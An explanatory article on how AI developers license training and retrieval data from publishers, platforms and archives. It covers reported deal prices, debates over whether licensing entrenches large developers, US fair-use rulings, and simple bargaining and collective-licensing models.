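# Training data licensing and control over what shapes AI models' values

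## What AI developers buy and where it enters a model

In training data licensing, owners of text, images, sound and live information sell AI companies access to their material. The buyers are developers, the companies or groups that train AI models, such as OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic. The sellers, or licensors, include social platforms, newspapers, picture libraries and the foundation behind Wikipedia. Nearly all publicly known deals date from 2023 or later. Prices range from a few thousand dollars for one book to a reported $250 million for a newspaper group.

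Some people fear that paid access to training data will leave the AI market to the few companies that can afford it. Others ask whether data suppliers gain power over what models say and over model values. Here, "model values" means the consistent preferences and judgements a model shows in its choices and answers, and implies nothing about inner experience. Assessing either issue requires knowing where data enters a model, because the same newspaper article can be used at several stages of development and has a different effect at each.

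### One archive and one forum

AI developers buy access to material such as the archive of the Associated Press (AP), the American news agency, and threads from forums like Reddit or Stack Exchange, a family of question-and-answer sites.

Both can go into pretraining, the first and longest stage of training. The developer removes duplicates and junk, and software splits the remaining text into tokens, the units a model reads, each about three quarters of an English word. The model then goes through the text, predicting each token from the ones before it. The UK government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that nobody has to label the data for this, which is one reason pretraining can use so much of it. If the model gave probability p to the token that came next, the penalty is −ln p, so the penalty is 4.6 for a token it rated at 1% and 0.7 for a token it rated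 at 50%. The training software then slightly adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, in the direction that would have lowered the total penalty.

Since the penalty adds up token by token, a source influences the parameters roughly in proportion to its share of the training data. Commercial developers seldom publish those shares, but academic groups do. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026) describes training small models on a mix of about 60 billion tokens, of which 11.9% came from Reddit, 8.8% from a collection of news pages and 6.0% from Wikipedia. The researchers built that mix for their own purposes, so it doesn't show what goes into Claude or Gemini, but it gives an idea of how large a share forum posts can have.

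Midtraining comes next and is a shorter stage of the same kind, on selected text. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) notes that the term has no standard definition and uses it for any phase that comes between the first and last stages and is between them in size. Nvidia's Nemotron-4 models, for instance, had 8 trillion tokens of general pretraining and then 1 trillion of midtraining, according to the survey *Mid-Training of Large Language Models* (2025). Developers use midtraining to give their best sources more weight or to improve the model where it is weak. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes a midtraining run of 150 billion tokens, after 1.2 trillion of pretraining, that aimed mainly to fix weaknesses in mathematics and code. Stack Exchange text made up 0.56 billion of the midtraining tokens, or 0.4%.

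A small archive carries more weight in midtraining because that stage uses less data. A billion tokens of news would be less than a tenth of a percent of that model's pretraining data but about two thirds of a percent of its midtraining data, so each article would count eight times as much.

Post-training covers the stages that teach a model how to behave. For ChatGPT, according to the UK government, people first write example answers to sample prompts, then rank the model's own answers from best to worst. A second model, trained on the rankings, scores further answers automatically, and the developer adjusts the first model towards high scores. Fine-tuning is the general term for further training of an existing model on a smaller, chosen dataset. Forum threads, in which people ask questions, others reply and readers vote, suit post-training much better than news archives, whose articles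 rarely answer anyone's question. Rob Kelly reports in Media & the Machine's *The 7 Deal Points of AI Content Licensing Agreements* that Stack Overflow, the programming site in the Stack Exchange family, now charges AI developers for access to its users' questions, which show what people want to know.

The last point of entry comes after training. Grounding means fetching current documents when a user asks a question and basing the answer on them. The service searches for documents that match the question and gives them to the model along with it, leaving the model's parameters unchanged. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. On election night, 3 November 2026, people who asked Anthropic's assistant Claude for the latest polling data got up-to-the-minute answers credited to the AP. *Anthropic Just Paid a News Publisher for the First Time* (Ehsan, 2026) traces these answers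 to a licence that Anthropic and the AP signed just before the vote. An archive could not have supplied these numbers, because they did not exist when Anthropic trained the model.

The AP licensed its archive to OpenAI in 2023, and in January 2025 Google announced that the agency would supply a real-time feed for Gemini.

### Training rights and display rights

Contracts treat training rights and display rights as separate goods. Training rights let a developer use content to change a model, while display rights let it quote, summarise or show content in the model's answers. The academic publisher Wiley sold training rights to previously published books for a single payment of $23 million. The Washington Post's agreement with OpenAI appears to cover display rights, because ChatGPT shows summaries, quotations and links to the paper's reporting and, as Media & the Machine points out, the announcement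 did not mention training.

If both licences ended tomorrow, OpenAI would stop fetching the Post's articles and its next answer would not use them. Wiley's books would already have changed the model's parameters, and the clean way to undo that would be to train the model again without the books. Text used in training also has some slight effect on all of a model's answers, including those on unrelated subjects, and readers can't see that effect. Text used for display affects only the answers for which the service fetched it, but it may supply their whole content, often with the publisher's name attached. Concerns about a model's values are therefore mostly about training rights, while what a chatbot tells people on polling day has more to do with display rights.

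One contract can cover both training and continuing use, at separate prices. Axel Springer, the German publisher of Politico and Business Insider, gets a one-off sum from OpenAI for training and a larger annual fee for continuing use. The most detailed breakdown of payments by use so far is in a collective licence that Yahoo became the first company to take, in November 2026. *Yahoo becomes first licensee of “Spotify-like” collective AI content licensing model* (Deck, 2026) quotes terms that base payment on how much content the AI product uses, whether it grounds an answer or displays the text, and whether it credits the publisher. An article that only helps to check a fact may earn less than one that appears in the answer.

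### Who sells, and for how much

Prices become public when companies disclose them to investors, in filings and on earnings calls, or when journalists report them, usually from unnamed sources. Company disclosures are more reliable, but most of the well-known figures come from journalists, including the largest one here. The Wall Street Journal, which News Corp owns, reported that OpenAI would pay News Corp over $250 million, a sum that includes credits for OpenAI's technology as well as cash.

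Social platforms sell what their users wrote. Quartz, which has collected many of the known prices, lists Reddit's agreement with Google among the largest. News publishers are the most numerous and varied sellers. Meta started buying late and has signed deals quickly. One of its partners, People Inc., calls its contract "all-you-can-eat". Meta's newest deal, with Condé Nast, became known only because Condé Nast's departing chief executive mentioned it at a staff meeting of about 5,000 people, according to two sources in *Condé Nast strikes AI licensing deal with Meta* (Davies, 2026). The Columbia Journalism Review (CJR) notes that the New York Times is suing OpenAI while selling to Amazon for a reported $20 million to $25 million a year. *Who's suing AI and who's signing latest* (Tobitt, 2026) cites lower estimates, of $5 million and $3 million a year, for OpenAI's deals with India's two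 largest newspaper groups.

Scholarly publishers can sell an old catalogue once and keep selling new work. Image libraries were early sellers, and Shutterstock told Bloomberg that it expected $138 million from AI licensing in 2024. The record companies mostly sued first. Warner Music reached its agreement with the song generator Suno after settling an infringement claim. CMS's *AI developers pivot to licensing* (2025) describes the agreement as covering the voices and likenesses of artists who choose to take part. Its price has not been published, but Oderinwale and Kazlauskas (2025), in *The Economics of AI Training Data*, found independent music selling at €0.30 to €2 a track.

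Anyone can reuse Wikipedia's text for free, even commercially, but Amazon, Meta and Microsoft pay the Wikimedia Foundation for access to it. *AI Giants Share Wikipedia's Costs* explains that this access is faster and more complete than a crawler could manage, and that it includes revisions as editors make them. Public libraries and archives have hardly begun to license their collections. The British government is running a 12-month pilot of an exchange through which they could do so, and the official in charge told Pinsent Masons, a law firm, that institutions might take part if they see "value in it". The closest thing to a price for an archive comes from a commercial one, the documentary company Curiosity Stream.

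| Licensor | Buyer and date | Price | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit (social platform) | Google, early 2024 | About $60 million a year | Press report, in Quartz |
| News Corp (news) | OpenAI, May 2024 | Over $250 million over five years | Press report, in Quartz |
| News Corp (news) | Meta, March 2026 | Up to $50 million a year for three years | Press report, in Davies |
| Condé Nast (magazines) | Meta, reported 30 November 2026 | Not known | Press report, in Davies |
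| Wiley (scholarly) | Unnamed company, fiscal 2024 | $23 million, once | Company statement, in Media & the Machine |
| Informa (scholarly) | Microsoft, 2024 | Over $10 million at the start, then recurring payments | Company statement, in Media & the Machine |
| Shutterstock (images) | Several large technology companies, by 2024 | $25 million to $50 million each | Company statement, in Quartz |
| Warner Music (music) | Suno, late 2025 | Not known | None published |
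| Wikimedia Foundation | Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and others, announced January 2026 | Not known | None published |
| Curiosity Stream (video archive) | Various, 2025 | $19.6 million for the year | Projection, in Media & the Machine |

The press figures are uncertain. Quartz puts Axel Springer's deal with OpenAI at about $13 million a year for three years, while Media & the Machine calls it a $25 million deal. The sums can also be small relative to the seller's size. News Corp's two deals together would bring in at most about $100 million a year, roughly 1% of its turnover, based on revenue of $2.28 billion in a single recent quarter. But supplying an existing archive costs almost nothing, and Kelly, who once ran such a business, calls the money "gravy" in The Media Copilot's *What 99 AI licensing deals reveal about the future of publishing* (2026).

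### From bulk archives to live access

Kelly also keeps a spreadsheet of every deal that a company has announced or a journalist has reported since January 2023. It held 91 deals in June 2026, when he published yearly totals in Media & the Machine's *AI Content Licensing Deals* (2026). By September it held 99.

| Year | All public deals | Deals with live access or attribution |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 12 | 2 |
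| 2024 | 28 | 11 |
| 2025 | No total given | 18 |
| 2026 (projected in June) | 36 | 34 |

He mentions a dip in 2025, but his own numbers make that doubtful. Of the 91 deals, 40 were from 2023 and 2024, which leaves 51 for 2025 and the first half of 2026. If that half-year matched the pace of his projection, it had about 18 deals, so 2025 had about 33, more than 2024.

Live access went from a sixth of the deals in 2023 to nearly all of those projected for 2026. Training has become less dominant over the same period. By Kelly's account, the vast majority of deals announced in 2024 included training, whereas roughly 40 to 50 percent now emphasise it. A contract can include training without emphasising it, so part of the fall may come from the difference in wording. If nearly every new deal has live access and close to half emphasise training, many developers are buying both.

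Another list, Open Data Labs' *Major AI Training Data Deals (2020–2025)*, suggests that the shift from training to retrieval came earlier. It tags 22 deals from 2024 as retrieval and three as training. But 18 of the 22 are with the AI search engine Perplexity, whose partners the compilers entered one by one, and many of the biggest deals have no tag. Licensing is probably still moving toward retrieval. Britain's Publishers Association, whose findings appear in STM's *UK Publishers Association publishes comprehensive account of AI content licensing*, dates training deals for books and journals to 2023 and calls licensing for retrieval a growing segment.

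Google may be moving the other way. In June 2026 it was reportedly seeking broader permissions from publishers, including permission to train on their content, according to MediaPost's *Google Looks To Reportedly Broaden Publisher Licensing Deals* (2026). Kelly himself does not think the market for training data is finished.

All these counts depend on what people chose to make public. A former dealmaker at Meta told Kelly that there could be 50 to 100 private deals for each public one, a guess that nobody outside the companies can check. The totals also depend on which kinds of deal each compiler includes. Brown (2025), in *Platforms and Publishers*, had confirmed 100 deals covering 704 news brands by February 2025, including agreements to share revenue, when Kelly's list had little more than 40. Counts that include music, film and other creative work are higher still. A study for the record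 industry, covered in Music Week's *BPI report* (2026), found 274 agreements, and *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026) reports about 280 by April 2026. The trend within one list is therefore more reliable than a comparison of totals between lists.

### Fair use, and paying anyway

Fair use is the US copyright rule that allows some copying without permission. According to the UK government, courts decide each case by weighing the purpose of the copying (including whether it is "transformative"), the nature of the original work, how much of it was copied, and the effect on its market.

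Many developers rely on fair use for training, and the courts have not settled how far it covers them. Anthropic relied on it more consistently than most. As late as August 2026, media executives said the company thought fair use covered its use of publishers' content and had no plans for licences, but three months later it paid the AP.

Anthropic seems to have paid for news mainly to get access to it. *被网站“断粮”，Anthropic首次掏钱买新闻内容授权* (2026), 凤凰网's Chinese account of a story Adweek broke, reports that publishers had been blocking Anthropic's crawlers, the programs that collect web pages, and that Claude struggled with questions about current events without fresh news. Winning in court on fair use would not have solved this, because fair use excuses copying but does not oblige a website to admit crawlers or send new figures by the minute. Copyright does not protect facts, so Anthropic did not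 need an author's permission to use a polling number, but it did need someone to deliver the number quickly and reliably.

Blocking has also become easier. Cloudflare, whose network carries about a fifth of all websites, already offered customers tools to block AI crawlers, and in July 2025 it began blocking them by default on new sites. Media & the Machine's *AI Content Deals Hit New High* counts 10 deals before that change and 22 in the months after. The change may have contributed to the increase, but Kelly also credits Microsoft's wish to depend less on OpenAI and Meta's hurry to catch up, either of which could have produced it without any blocking. He also suspects that OpenAI pays partly to reduce the risk of lawsuits and to stay on good terms with publishers it may need later. Ithaka S+R, a research group that follows scholarly publishing, says in its *Generative AI Licensing Agreement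 Tracker* that buyers of journals and books get "easy, reliable, and legal access."

Rights holders cite these deals as evidence that developers can license their training data and should therefore have to. The legal scholar Matthew Sag replies that several of the best-known agreements have more to do with dependable access and retrieval than with copyright permission for training. His example is Reddit, which does not own the copyright in its users' posts. Some who speak for creators accept the distinction but complain about it. Reema Selhi told a UK Parliament committee that many rights holders gain nothing from such agreements, because AI companies do not think they need to clear copyright at all. At the same hearing, Ed Newton-Rex said there was plenty of interest in real licences and that he personally knew of many that the press had not reported. The public evidence fits Sag's account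 better on this point. The UK government found that many of the announced deals, even those that include training licences, pay for access to paywalled or privately held works, not for permission to use publicly accessible pages.

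## The view that paid data access entrenches the largest developers

In *The False Hope of Content Licensing at Internet Scale* (2025), Matthew Sag argues that no developer could license enough text to build a leading language model. Several economists and lawyers argue that higher data costs protect the largest developers from competition.

### Too many owners, too little from each

Leading models train on trillions of tokens from the public web, and that text has millions of owners. A developer would have to find, negotiate with and pay each one, yet Sag puts the marginal contribution of a single book or post at "approximately zero". The negotiation would cost more than the work is worth to the buyer. Condé Nast can sell because its large collection is worth more than the cost of one contract. But few owners are that large, and some of the obvious candidates already belong to big technology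 companies.

Even a large archive is tiny next to a training corpus. Sag and Peter Yu calculated that the New York Times would need about 316,000 years to produce the 15 trillion tokens that Meta used to train Llama 3. One newspaper's text would also lack the variety that a general model needs. The difficulty of licensing enough data depends on the product, though. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Generative AI Training* (2025) contrasts a leading language model with a music model that only has to make simple jingles.

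Sag's calculation applies to pretraining. It matters less for midtraining and grounding, where one good archive can make a difference. It also doesn't show that licensing protects big companies, because if nobody can license the whole web, a rule requiring it would hurt OpenAI as well as a startup. Anyone arguing that licensing entrenches the largest developers has to explain why it would burden smaller developers more.

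### An input that owners can share or fence off

Economists call data nonrival because one developer can train on an article without using it up for others, unlike a barrel of oil. Data is also partly excludable, since an owner can put it behind a paywall, but anyone who gets through can copy it. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas think that restrictions on crawling have now made data excludable in practice.

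Letting one more developer train on an archive costs almost nothing, so the archive does the most good when every developer can use it. But its owner may earn more by charging for access, and more still by selling one buyer exclusive access at a premium, because data is worth less to a buyer when rivals also have it. Copyright law accepts some of the loss that comes from restricting access. *Market Design for AI* (Dai, Farboodi and colleagues, 2026) explains that exclusive rights give people a reason to create but raise costs for those who build on earlier work.

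Data is also awkward to buy. A buyer can't judge a dataset without examining it, and anyone who examines it can copy it. Its legal status may remain unclear even after an investigation. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas expect these problems to make brokers gatekeepers, which raises the cost of each transaction. A company with a large legal department can absorb that cost more easily than a startup can.

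Azoulay, Krieger and Nagaraj, in *Old Moats for New Models*, count data among AI's "complementary assets", the things a company needs besides the invention itself to make money from it. They doubt that patents or secrecy will keep newcomers out for long, but they expect control of such assets, including computing power, non-public training data and user feedback, to do so, leaving startups to build applications on other companies' models. Their counterexample is protein-structure prediction, where the training data was mostly public and a university group produced RoseTTAFold soon after Google DeepMind's AlphaFold. The computing needs were also within an academic laboratory's reach, so we can't tell from this case how much the open data contributed.

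Discussions of entrenchment often conflate four mechanisms that require different remedies: licences add a fixed cost, some contracts shut out rivals, large developers own data that nobody else can buy, and free public data disappears.

### Licences as a fixed cost

*Content Licensing Agreements Will Concentrate Markets Without Standardized Access* (Peukert, 2025) points out that a developer needs capital and specialist staff to negotiate large agreements, audit them and integrate the content. Much of that expense is the same whether the developer has a thousand customers or a billion.

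Suppose that a competitive model requires a bundle of licences costing $300 million a year. That is 1.5% of revenue for a company with $20 billion in revenue, but six times the revenue of a company with $50 million. The smaller company would have to grow sixtyfold before the bill fell to a tenth of its revenue. The bundle is hypothetical but not absurdly large. The reported prices of OpenAI's deals with News Corp, Axel Springer and the magazine publisher Dotdash Meredith, Google's with Reddit, and Amazon's with the New York Times add up to about $160 million a year, without any books, music or pictures.

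However, prices can scale with use or revenue. Yahoo's collective licence already ties payment to use, and at 1.5% of revenue, the small company would owe $750,000. Peukert himself proposes a statutory licence, under which any qualified developer could train on copyrighted web material for a regulated fee and larger companies would pay more. A study for the European Parliament (2025) also favours statutory licensing and warns that private markets alone may leave developers with high clearance costs and too little data.

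Jia, Oala and colleagues (2026), in *A Sustainable AI Economy Needs Data Deals That Work for Generators*, examined 73 public deals and found that payment was often a lump sum. Pricing by the item doesn't remove the largest developers' advantage either. The picture library Freepik licensed about 200 million images at two to four cents each, roughly $6 million in all. A startup licensing the same images at the same rate would pay as much as Google.

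Lemley and Noti-Victor (2025), in *Anticompetitive Acquiescence in AI Content Licensing*, argue that big companies' licensing deals make it riskier for a small developer to rely on fair use instead of buying data. When courts weigh harm to a work's market, they increasingly count lost licence fees if a licensing market exists, and each deal is evidence of such a market. OpenAI may therefore benefit from paying for data it could have used for free, because it trained its early models without paying and later entrants may have to pay from the start. They cite music streaming, where established services paid an arguably duplicate royalty for almost a decade before Congress made it compulsory.

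Lemley and Noti-Victor concede that this motive is hard to attribute to anyone, since a company unsure of winning in court has ordinary reasons to settle. A simpler explanation for Anthropic's deal with the AP is that Claude needed fresh news. Lemley represents Anthropic and Stability AI in some of the pending cases, and both companies would benefit if judges gave licensing deals little weight.

Jing (2026), in *Fears of Anticompetitive Acquiescence in AI Copyright Do Not Survive Empiricism*, replies that a precedent burdens a startup only if someone sues it. Suing a startup of four engineers for copyright infringement costs about as much as suing a large company, but the startup can't pay damages. With few exceptions, the defendants so far have been rich companies or startups with billions in backing. Similarly, in patent litigation, a one-standard-deviation increase in a company's cash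 roughly doubles its odds of being sued by a firm that owns patents but makes no products. Jing adds that collective licensing bodies could change this by making it cheap to bring claims against small companies.

The history of the song generator Suno provides evidence for both sides. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* quotes one of Suno's investors as saying that, had the company started out with record-label deals, "I probably wouldn't have invested in it." Having to pay for licences at the outset can therefore deter funding. Yet Suno entered the market without licences and signed with Warner only later, much as Jing's argument would predict. However, Jing's argument covers lawsuits, and a publisher can keep a startup out without suing by blocking its crawler.

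### Exclusive terms

An exclusive contract would shut out rivals even if every court found training to be fair use, at least where the owner can block other access to the data. Jing considers this the more durable threat to competition. The legal scholar Kristelia García believes the threat already exists, and sees OpenAI's deals with Reddit, the AP and News Corp, and Amazon's with the New York Times, as "data moats" around the two developers. A startup can't bid hundreds of millions of dollars or offer a publisher early access to the best AI tools as part of the payment.

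Three of García's four examples are weak. Reddit has sold to both Google and OpenAI, the AP to OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and News Corp to OpenAI and Meta. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas describe most licences as non-exclusive. Their table of 24 major deals marks only three as exclusive. Two of those are corporate investments: Meta's stake in the data-labelling company Scale AI and Salesforce's purchase of the software company Informatica. The third is News Corp's agreement with OpenAI, which did not stop Meta from signing with News Corp less than two years later.

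Private contracts may be stricter. The European think tank cep reports in *Competition in GenAI Updated Assessment* that exclusive deals between major developers and publishers are spreading. Peukert also worries about contracts that favour one buyer without being exclusive, through volume discounts or early access. Outsiders can seldom check for such terms. A developer can also tie in a publisher by paying partly in credits for its own software, as OpenAI did with News Corp, because a newsroom that builds its systems on those tools will find them costly to replace. This makes it harder for rivals to win the publisher as a customer, but it doesn't necessarily stop them from licensing its archive.

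### Data that large developers already own

Some data is never offered for sale. In *Layered Data Layered Power*, Radsch (2026) divides the inputs to AI into a company's own data, licensed data, public data and synthetic data generated by models, and argues that they reinforce one another. A developer with a popular product can learn from its users, improve the product and attract more users. Azoulay and colleagues describe the same loop but think it is too early to say how strong it is, partly because training on human feedback can make a model's output less varied.

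Companies can also buy the owner of the data. García points to xAI's acquisition of Twitter and to Meta's investment in Scale AI. Very few developers could pay the $14.3 billion that Meta spent on 49% of Scale AI, which is more than fifty times the reported cash and credits in News Corp's five-year deal with OpenAI.

A company that owns a social platform can train on its posts. Licensing did not create this advantage, and making every licence free would not remove it, but high licence prices make it more valuable because competitors have to pay for similar text or do without.

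### When public sites close to everyone

When a website blocks all AI crawlers, the effects on developers are unequal. Developers that collected its pages years ago still have their copies, and rich ones can pay to regain access. García adds that collections made before about 2022 become more valuable as machine-written text fills the web. Peukert expects creators who feel exploited to put their work behind paywalls, which would leave small developers with older and more repetitive material.

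Old copies of data lose value too. In a field experiment, Peukert and colleagues found that personalised news recommendations stopped increasing clicks after a day and a half without fresh data on a reader's behaviour. News is an extreme case, since text about grammar or Roman history stays useful for much longer. But where freshness matters, even an established developer has to keep paying for new data, which favours developers that can afford it.

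The Mercatus Center's *Is Data Really a Barrier to Entry?* argues that open datasets and commercial sellers already give developers enough access. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas agree that free collections such as Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, limit what private sellers can charge. This helps newcomers only as long as the collections stay current. Fagan (2026) would have governments intervene only where owners are likely to withdraw valuable material and bargaining fails, using a standard, non-exclusive licence as the fallback.

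### Universities and open models

University researchers often need specialised text and have no product revenue to pay for it. A group at MIT identified about 12,000 papers on how to make metal oxides, extracted the recipes and used them to train a model that proposes recipes for other materials. Schneider, Zimmerman and Curylo write in *Working Group on Scholarly Content & Generative AI* (2026) that negotiating a licence for each such use is often prohibitively expensive and laborious.

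Contracts can also remove rights that researchers would otherwise have. An ebook licence may forbid computational analysis that fair use would permit on the printed copy. A rights holder could refuse to license articles to researchers building an alternative to existing measures of scientific impact, which would bias their training data. *Limitations of current copyright frameworks for large language models* warns that relying entirely on licences could reserve models trained on scientific literature for a few rich institutions.

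Charging by use or by revenue, the usual remedy for fixed costs, works badly for open models, whose parameters anyone can download. The developer can't count how often people use copies on their own machines, so it can't pay publishers per use. A revenue share is affordable for a developer with no revenue, but it gives the publisher nothing and so little reason to sign. Developers can avoid the problem by using Common Corpus, a collection of public-domain and openly licensed text, though Lemley and Noti-Victor say that it doesn't work well in every field. Azoulay and colleagues place some hope in a "rogue" technology giant that gives its models away to weaken its rivals. They had Meta in mind but were unsure how long its commitment would last.

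### Whether computing power is the larger barrier

Data may be a small part of what keeps newcomers out. cep considers computing power the most significant bottleneck, finds the market for models more competitive than it had expected, and says that concerns about training data have risen only moderately. Barnett (2026) sees little basis for antitrust action at this stage, because the large platforms compete with one another and with specialised developers. The Copyright Agency's *New UK report finds tech companies’ economic modelling defective* (2026) attributes the limits on AI growth to shortages of skills, computing capacity, energy and land, not to copyright. The agency collects fees for rights holders, so it has an interest in that conclusion, but the known prices also support it.

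In early 2024 Meta planned to have 350,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips by the end of the year, which Azoulay and colleagues value at about $10 billion. Jia and colleagues found data licensing deals with published prices totalling $677 million, some of it paid over several years. Meta's chips alone cost about fifteen times as much as all those licences combined. This comparison leaves out the 57 deals with unpublished prices, but they would have to be very large to reverse it.

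Data fees can still harm an entrant that faces high computing costs, since it may have to pay both. Bruegel (2024), a Brussels think tank, listed chips, computing costs and training data as bottlenecks and warned that strict copyright enforcement could make affordable data even scarcer. A startup can limit its computing costs by renting chips by the hour and beginning with a small model, or by adapting an open model and skipping pretraining, but a publisher that sells its archive for a flat fee offers no smaller portion. If better methods make training cheaper, licences will become a larger share of the cost of entry.

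## The view that licensing gives data owners fair bargaining power

Publishers and platforms that sell data see licensing as a way to correct their unequal relationship with AI developers, in which a few rich companies deal with a very large number of data owners. Veseling (2026), in *RSL's AI-use compensation plan for news*, quotes John Boyden, head of partnerships at a licensing collective, who says compensation from AI for the vast majority of publishers is "effectively zero".

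### The case for paying

Under an unwritten bargain, search engines used to copy a little of each web page and send visitors in return, and the site earned money from those visitors through advertising or subscriptions. A chatbot that answers the question itself gives people less reason to visit. In a survey by the Reuters Institute, a journalism research centre at Oxford, a third of users said they consistently clicked through to the sources of AI search answers, and 28% said they rarely or never did. Doug Leeds, who co-founded Boyden's collective, compares AI crawlers to Napster, the file-sharing service of 1999 to 2001. He argues that Napster gave people a better way to get music but would eventually have bankrupted the musicians and labels it depended on.

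Jia and colleagues make a similar argument about training data. They expect the supply of varied, high-quality data to shrink if the people who produce it get no share of the proceeds, and this would hurt developers too. They build on "data as labour", an idea promoted by the economist Glen Weyl, that people should be paid for producing data as they are for other work. The prediction is plausible for news, which is expensive to produce and soon goes out of date, but weaker for forum posts, which people wrote for years without expecting money.

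Some supporters of licensing object to any use without consent, even if the owner is paid. RSL Collective's *Fair Pay* says that all content owners have the right to control who trains AI on their work and for what purpose. Copyright has never given owners such complete control, and fair use is one of the limits on their rights. President Trump, quoted in *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance*, said in 2025 that paying for every article or book was "not doable" and compared training to a person reading.

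Supporters also expect a working market to reward good data, but a developer can value a work highly without paying its author. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Bartz v. Anthropic PBC* (2025), Anthropic came to value well-written books because its customers wanted Claude to write well. It first took such books from pirate sites and later bought print copies, often second-hand, and authors earn nothing from second-hand sales.

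### How bargaining sets the price

Economists explain the price of a licence by what each side would have without one. Suppose a developer gains $100 million from licensing a publisher's archive and $70 million from its best alternative, such as using other sources. The developer will then pay at most $30 million for the licence. The publisher expects the deal to cost it $10 million in lost traffic, so it will accept no less than that. The $20 million difference is the surplus, the total gain to both sides from the deal. If they split it equally, each gains $10 million and the price is $20 million.

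If a licence is worth V to the developer, the developer's alternative is worth A, and the licensor loses C by granting the licence, then the surplus from a deal is V − A − C. Splitting that surplus equally gives a price of (V − A + C) / 2. If the surplus is negative, there is no deal.

| Situation | Developer's alternative | Licensor's loss from the deal | Surplus | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 70 | 10 | 20 | 20 |
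| Courts make unlicensed copying costlier | 40 | 10 | 50 | 35 |
| Good substitutes exist | 92 | 10 | −2 | No deal |
| The developer will copy the archive anyway, and the traffic will go regardless | 70 | 0 | 30 | 15 |

The last case explains much of the publishers' frustration. If the developer can copy an archive without permission, the publisher can't protect its traffic by refusing a deal, so it will settle for less. It receives 15 but loses 10 in traffic, which leaves it only 5 better off than if nobody had used the archive.

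An equal split is the usual prediction for two parties that are equally patient and equally willing to take risks. A publisher that urgently needs cash may have to accept less. If it got only a fifth of the surplus, the price at the starting point would be 14.

The price of a license depends on how hard the archive is to replace, not directly on the effort that went into it. Even an excellent newspaper may earn nothing from licensing if three others cover the same events equally well.

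### How the courts change the alternative

Copyright law affects the price of a licence by making unlicensed copying more or less risky. In *AI Licensing Isn't the Enemy of AI Innovation, It's the Backbone*, Kupferschmid (2026) counts over 100 copyright lawsuits against AI companies, most of which involve fair use. Two rulings from the same California court in June 2025 favoured developers on training, for very different reasons.

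In *Bartz*, three authors sued Anthropic, which had downloaded over seven million pirated copies of books in 2021 and 2022. In 2024 it hired a former head of partnerships at Google's book-scanning project to find a lawful source of books. He wrote to major publishers about licences, let the conversations lapse, and had his team buy millions of print books, which contractors cut up and scanned. Judge William Alsup ruled that training on the books and scanning the purchased copies were fair use, but that building a permanent library from pirated copies was not.

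Under Alsup's ruling, a developer can buy one copy of any book on sale and scan it, which is a cheap alternative to licensing. This option doesn't work for a live news feed or for material that its owner has never sold.

*Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2025), decided two days later by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, shows how an alternative can end a negotiation. According to the opinion, Meta discussed spending up to $100 million on licences. Some publishers apparently ignored its approaches, only one proposed a price, and most turned out not to hold the rights, which individual authors had kept. Meta then confirmed that a pirate library contained most of the works that certain publishers could have licensed to it, and it stopped negotiating. In terms of the bargaining example, the library was a nearly perfect substitute and free.

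Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta, but only because the 13 authors had "made the wrong arguments". He thought unlicensed training would probably be illegal in most cases, since models can produce endless works that compete with the originals. He called this harm market dilution, but the authors had presented no evidence of it. Alsup had dismissed the same concern by comparing it to a complaint about teaching schoolchildren to write well. Chhabria replied that teaching children to write does not let one person produce countless competing books. He also doubted that rulings against developers would stop the technology, writing that if the works are as necessary as the companies say, the companies will find a way to pay for them.

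Both judges refused to count lost licence fees as market harm. Chhabria explained that counting them would be circular, because an owner can always claim to have lost the fee for the disputed use. Since neither ruling's reasoning depends on whether a market for training licences exists, the rulings weaken the fear that each licensing deal makes fair use harder for the next startup to prove.

Alsup ordered a trial over the pirated copies, and Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion. The Rio Times reports in *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (November 2026) that the settlement received final approval in July 2026. The settlement is more than twice as large as all the licence payments with published prices that Jia and colleagues found, combined. But because it covered piracy, it makes downloading from pirate sites look far more expensive while leaving buying and scanning books as cheap as before.

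Owners won more clearly in September 2026. According to the Rio Times, the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled that it was not fair use for ROSS Intelligence to train a competing search tool on case summaries from Westlaw, a legal database. The ruling strengthens the position of owners whose material is used to train a direct rival. But the court distinguished ROSS's tool from generative AI, so the ruling doesn't settle whether OpenAI or Google may train on news.

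The combined suits by authors and news publishers against OpenAI and Microsoft may do more to answer that question. They were still pending in November 2026, according to the Authors Alliance in *The Big Amici Party in the OpenAI Copyright Infringement Litigation*. The New York Times objects to what the chatbot shows users as well as to training, and warns that AI summaries and excerpts could "obviate the need" to pay for the newspaper. In *Bartz*, by contrast, nobody alleged that Claude had given users infringing text, and Alsup wrote that it would have been a different case if they had.

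A lawsuit can raise the price of a licence before a court decides the case. Suppose a developer's alternative to a licence will be worth 70 if it wins and 40 if it loses, and it thinks the two outcomes are equally likely. The alternative is then worth 55 on average, and the price is 27.5. This may be one reason OpenAI has signed so many licences while defending its right to train without them.

### Selling as a group

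A favourable ruling doesn't help an owner whose work is worth less than the cost of negotiating a contract. Collective licensing reduces that cost. One organisation grants a blanket licence to all its members' work, collects the fee and divides it among them, as ASCAP does for American songwriters. Copyright Clearance Center's *Collective Management Bridging Copyright History and the AI Future* (2026) argues that without such bodies, each use of a song or article would require direct negotiation with every rights holder. The center itself sells a collective licence for companies' internal use of AI and has announced another for training systems that outsiders will use.

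Selling together can also raise the price. Suppose either of two similar newspapers would add 6 to a model's value on its own, but both together would add only 8. A developer that already has one will pay at most 2 for the other. If they sell jointly, they can bargain over the full 8. Jia and colleagues suggest dividing the proceeds of such joint sales by the Shapley value, which averages what each member adds over every order in which they could join. Each newspaper adds 6 if it comes first and 2 if it comes second, so each gets 4. Nobody has shown that this calculation would work for a commercial model with millions of sources, and Jia and colleagues have not built a pilot.

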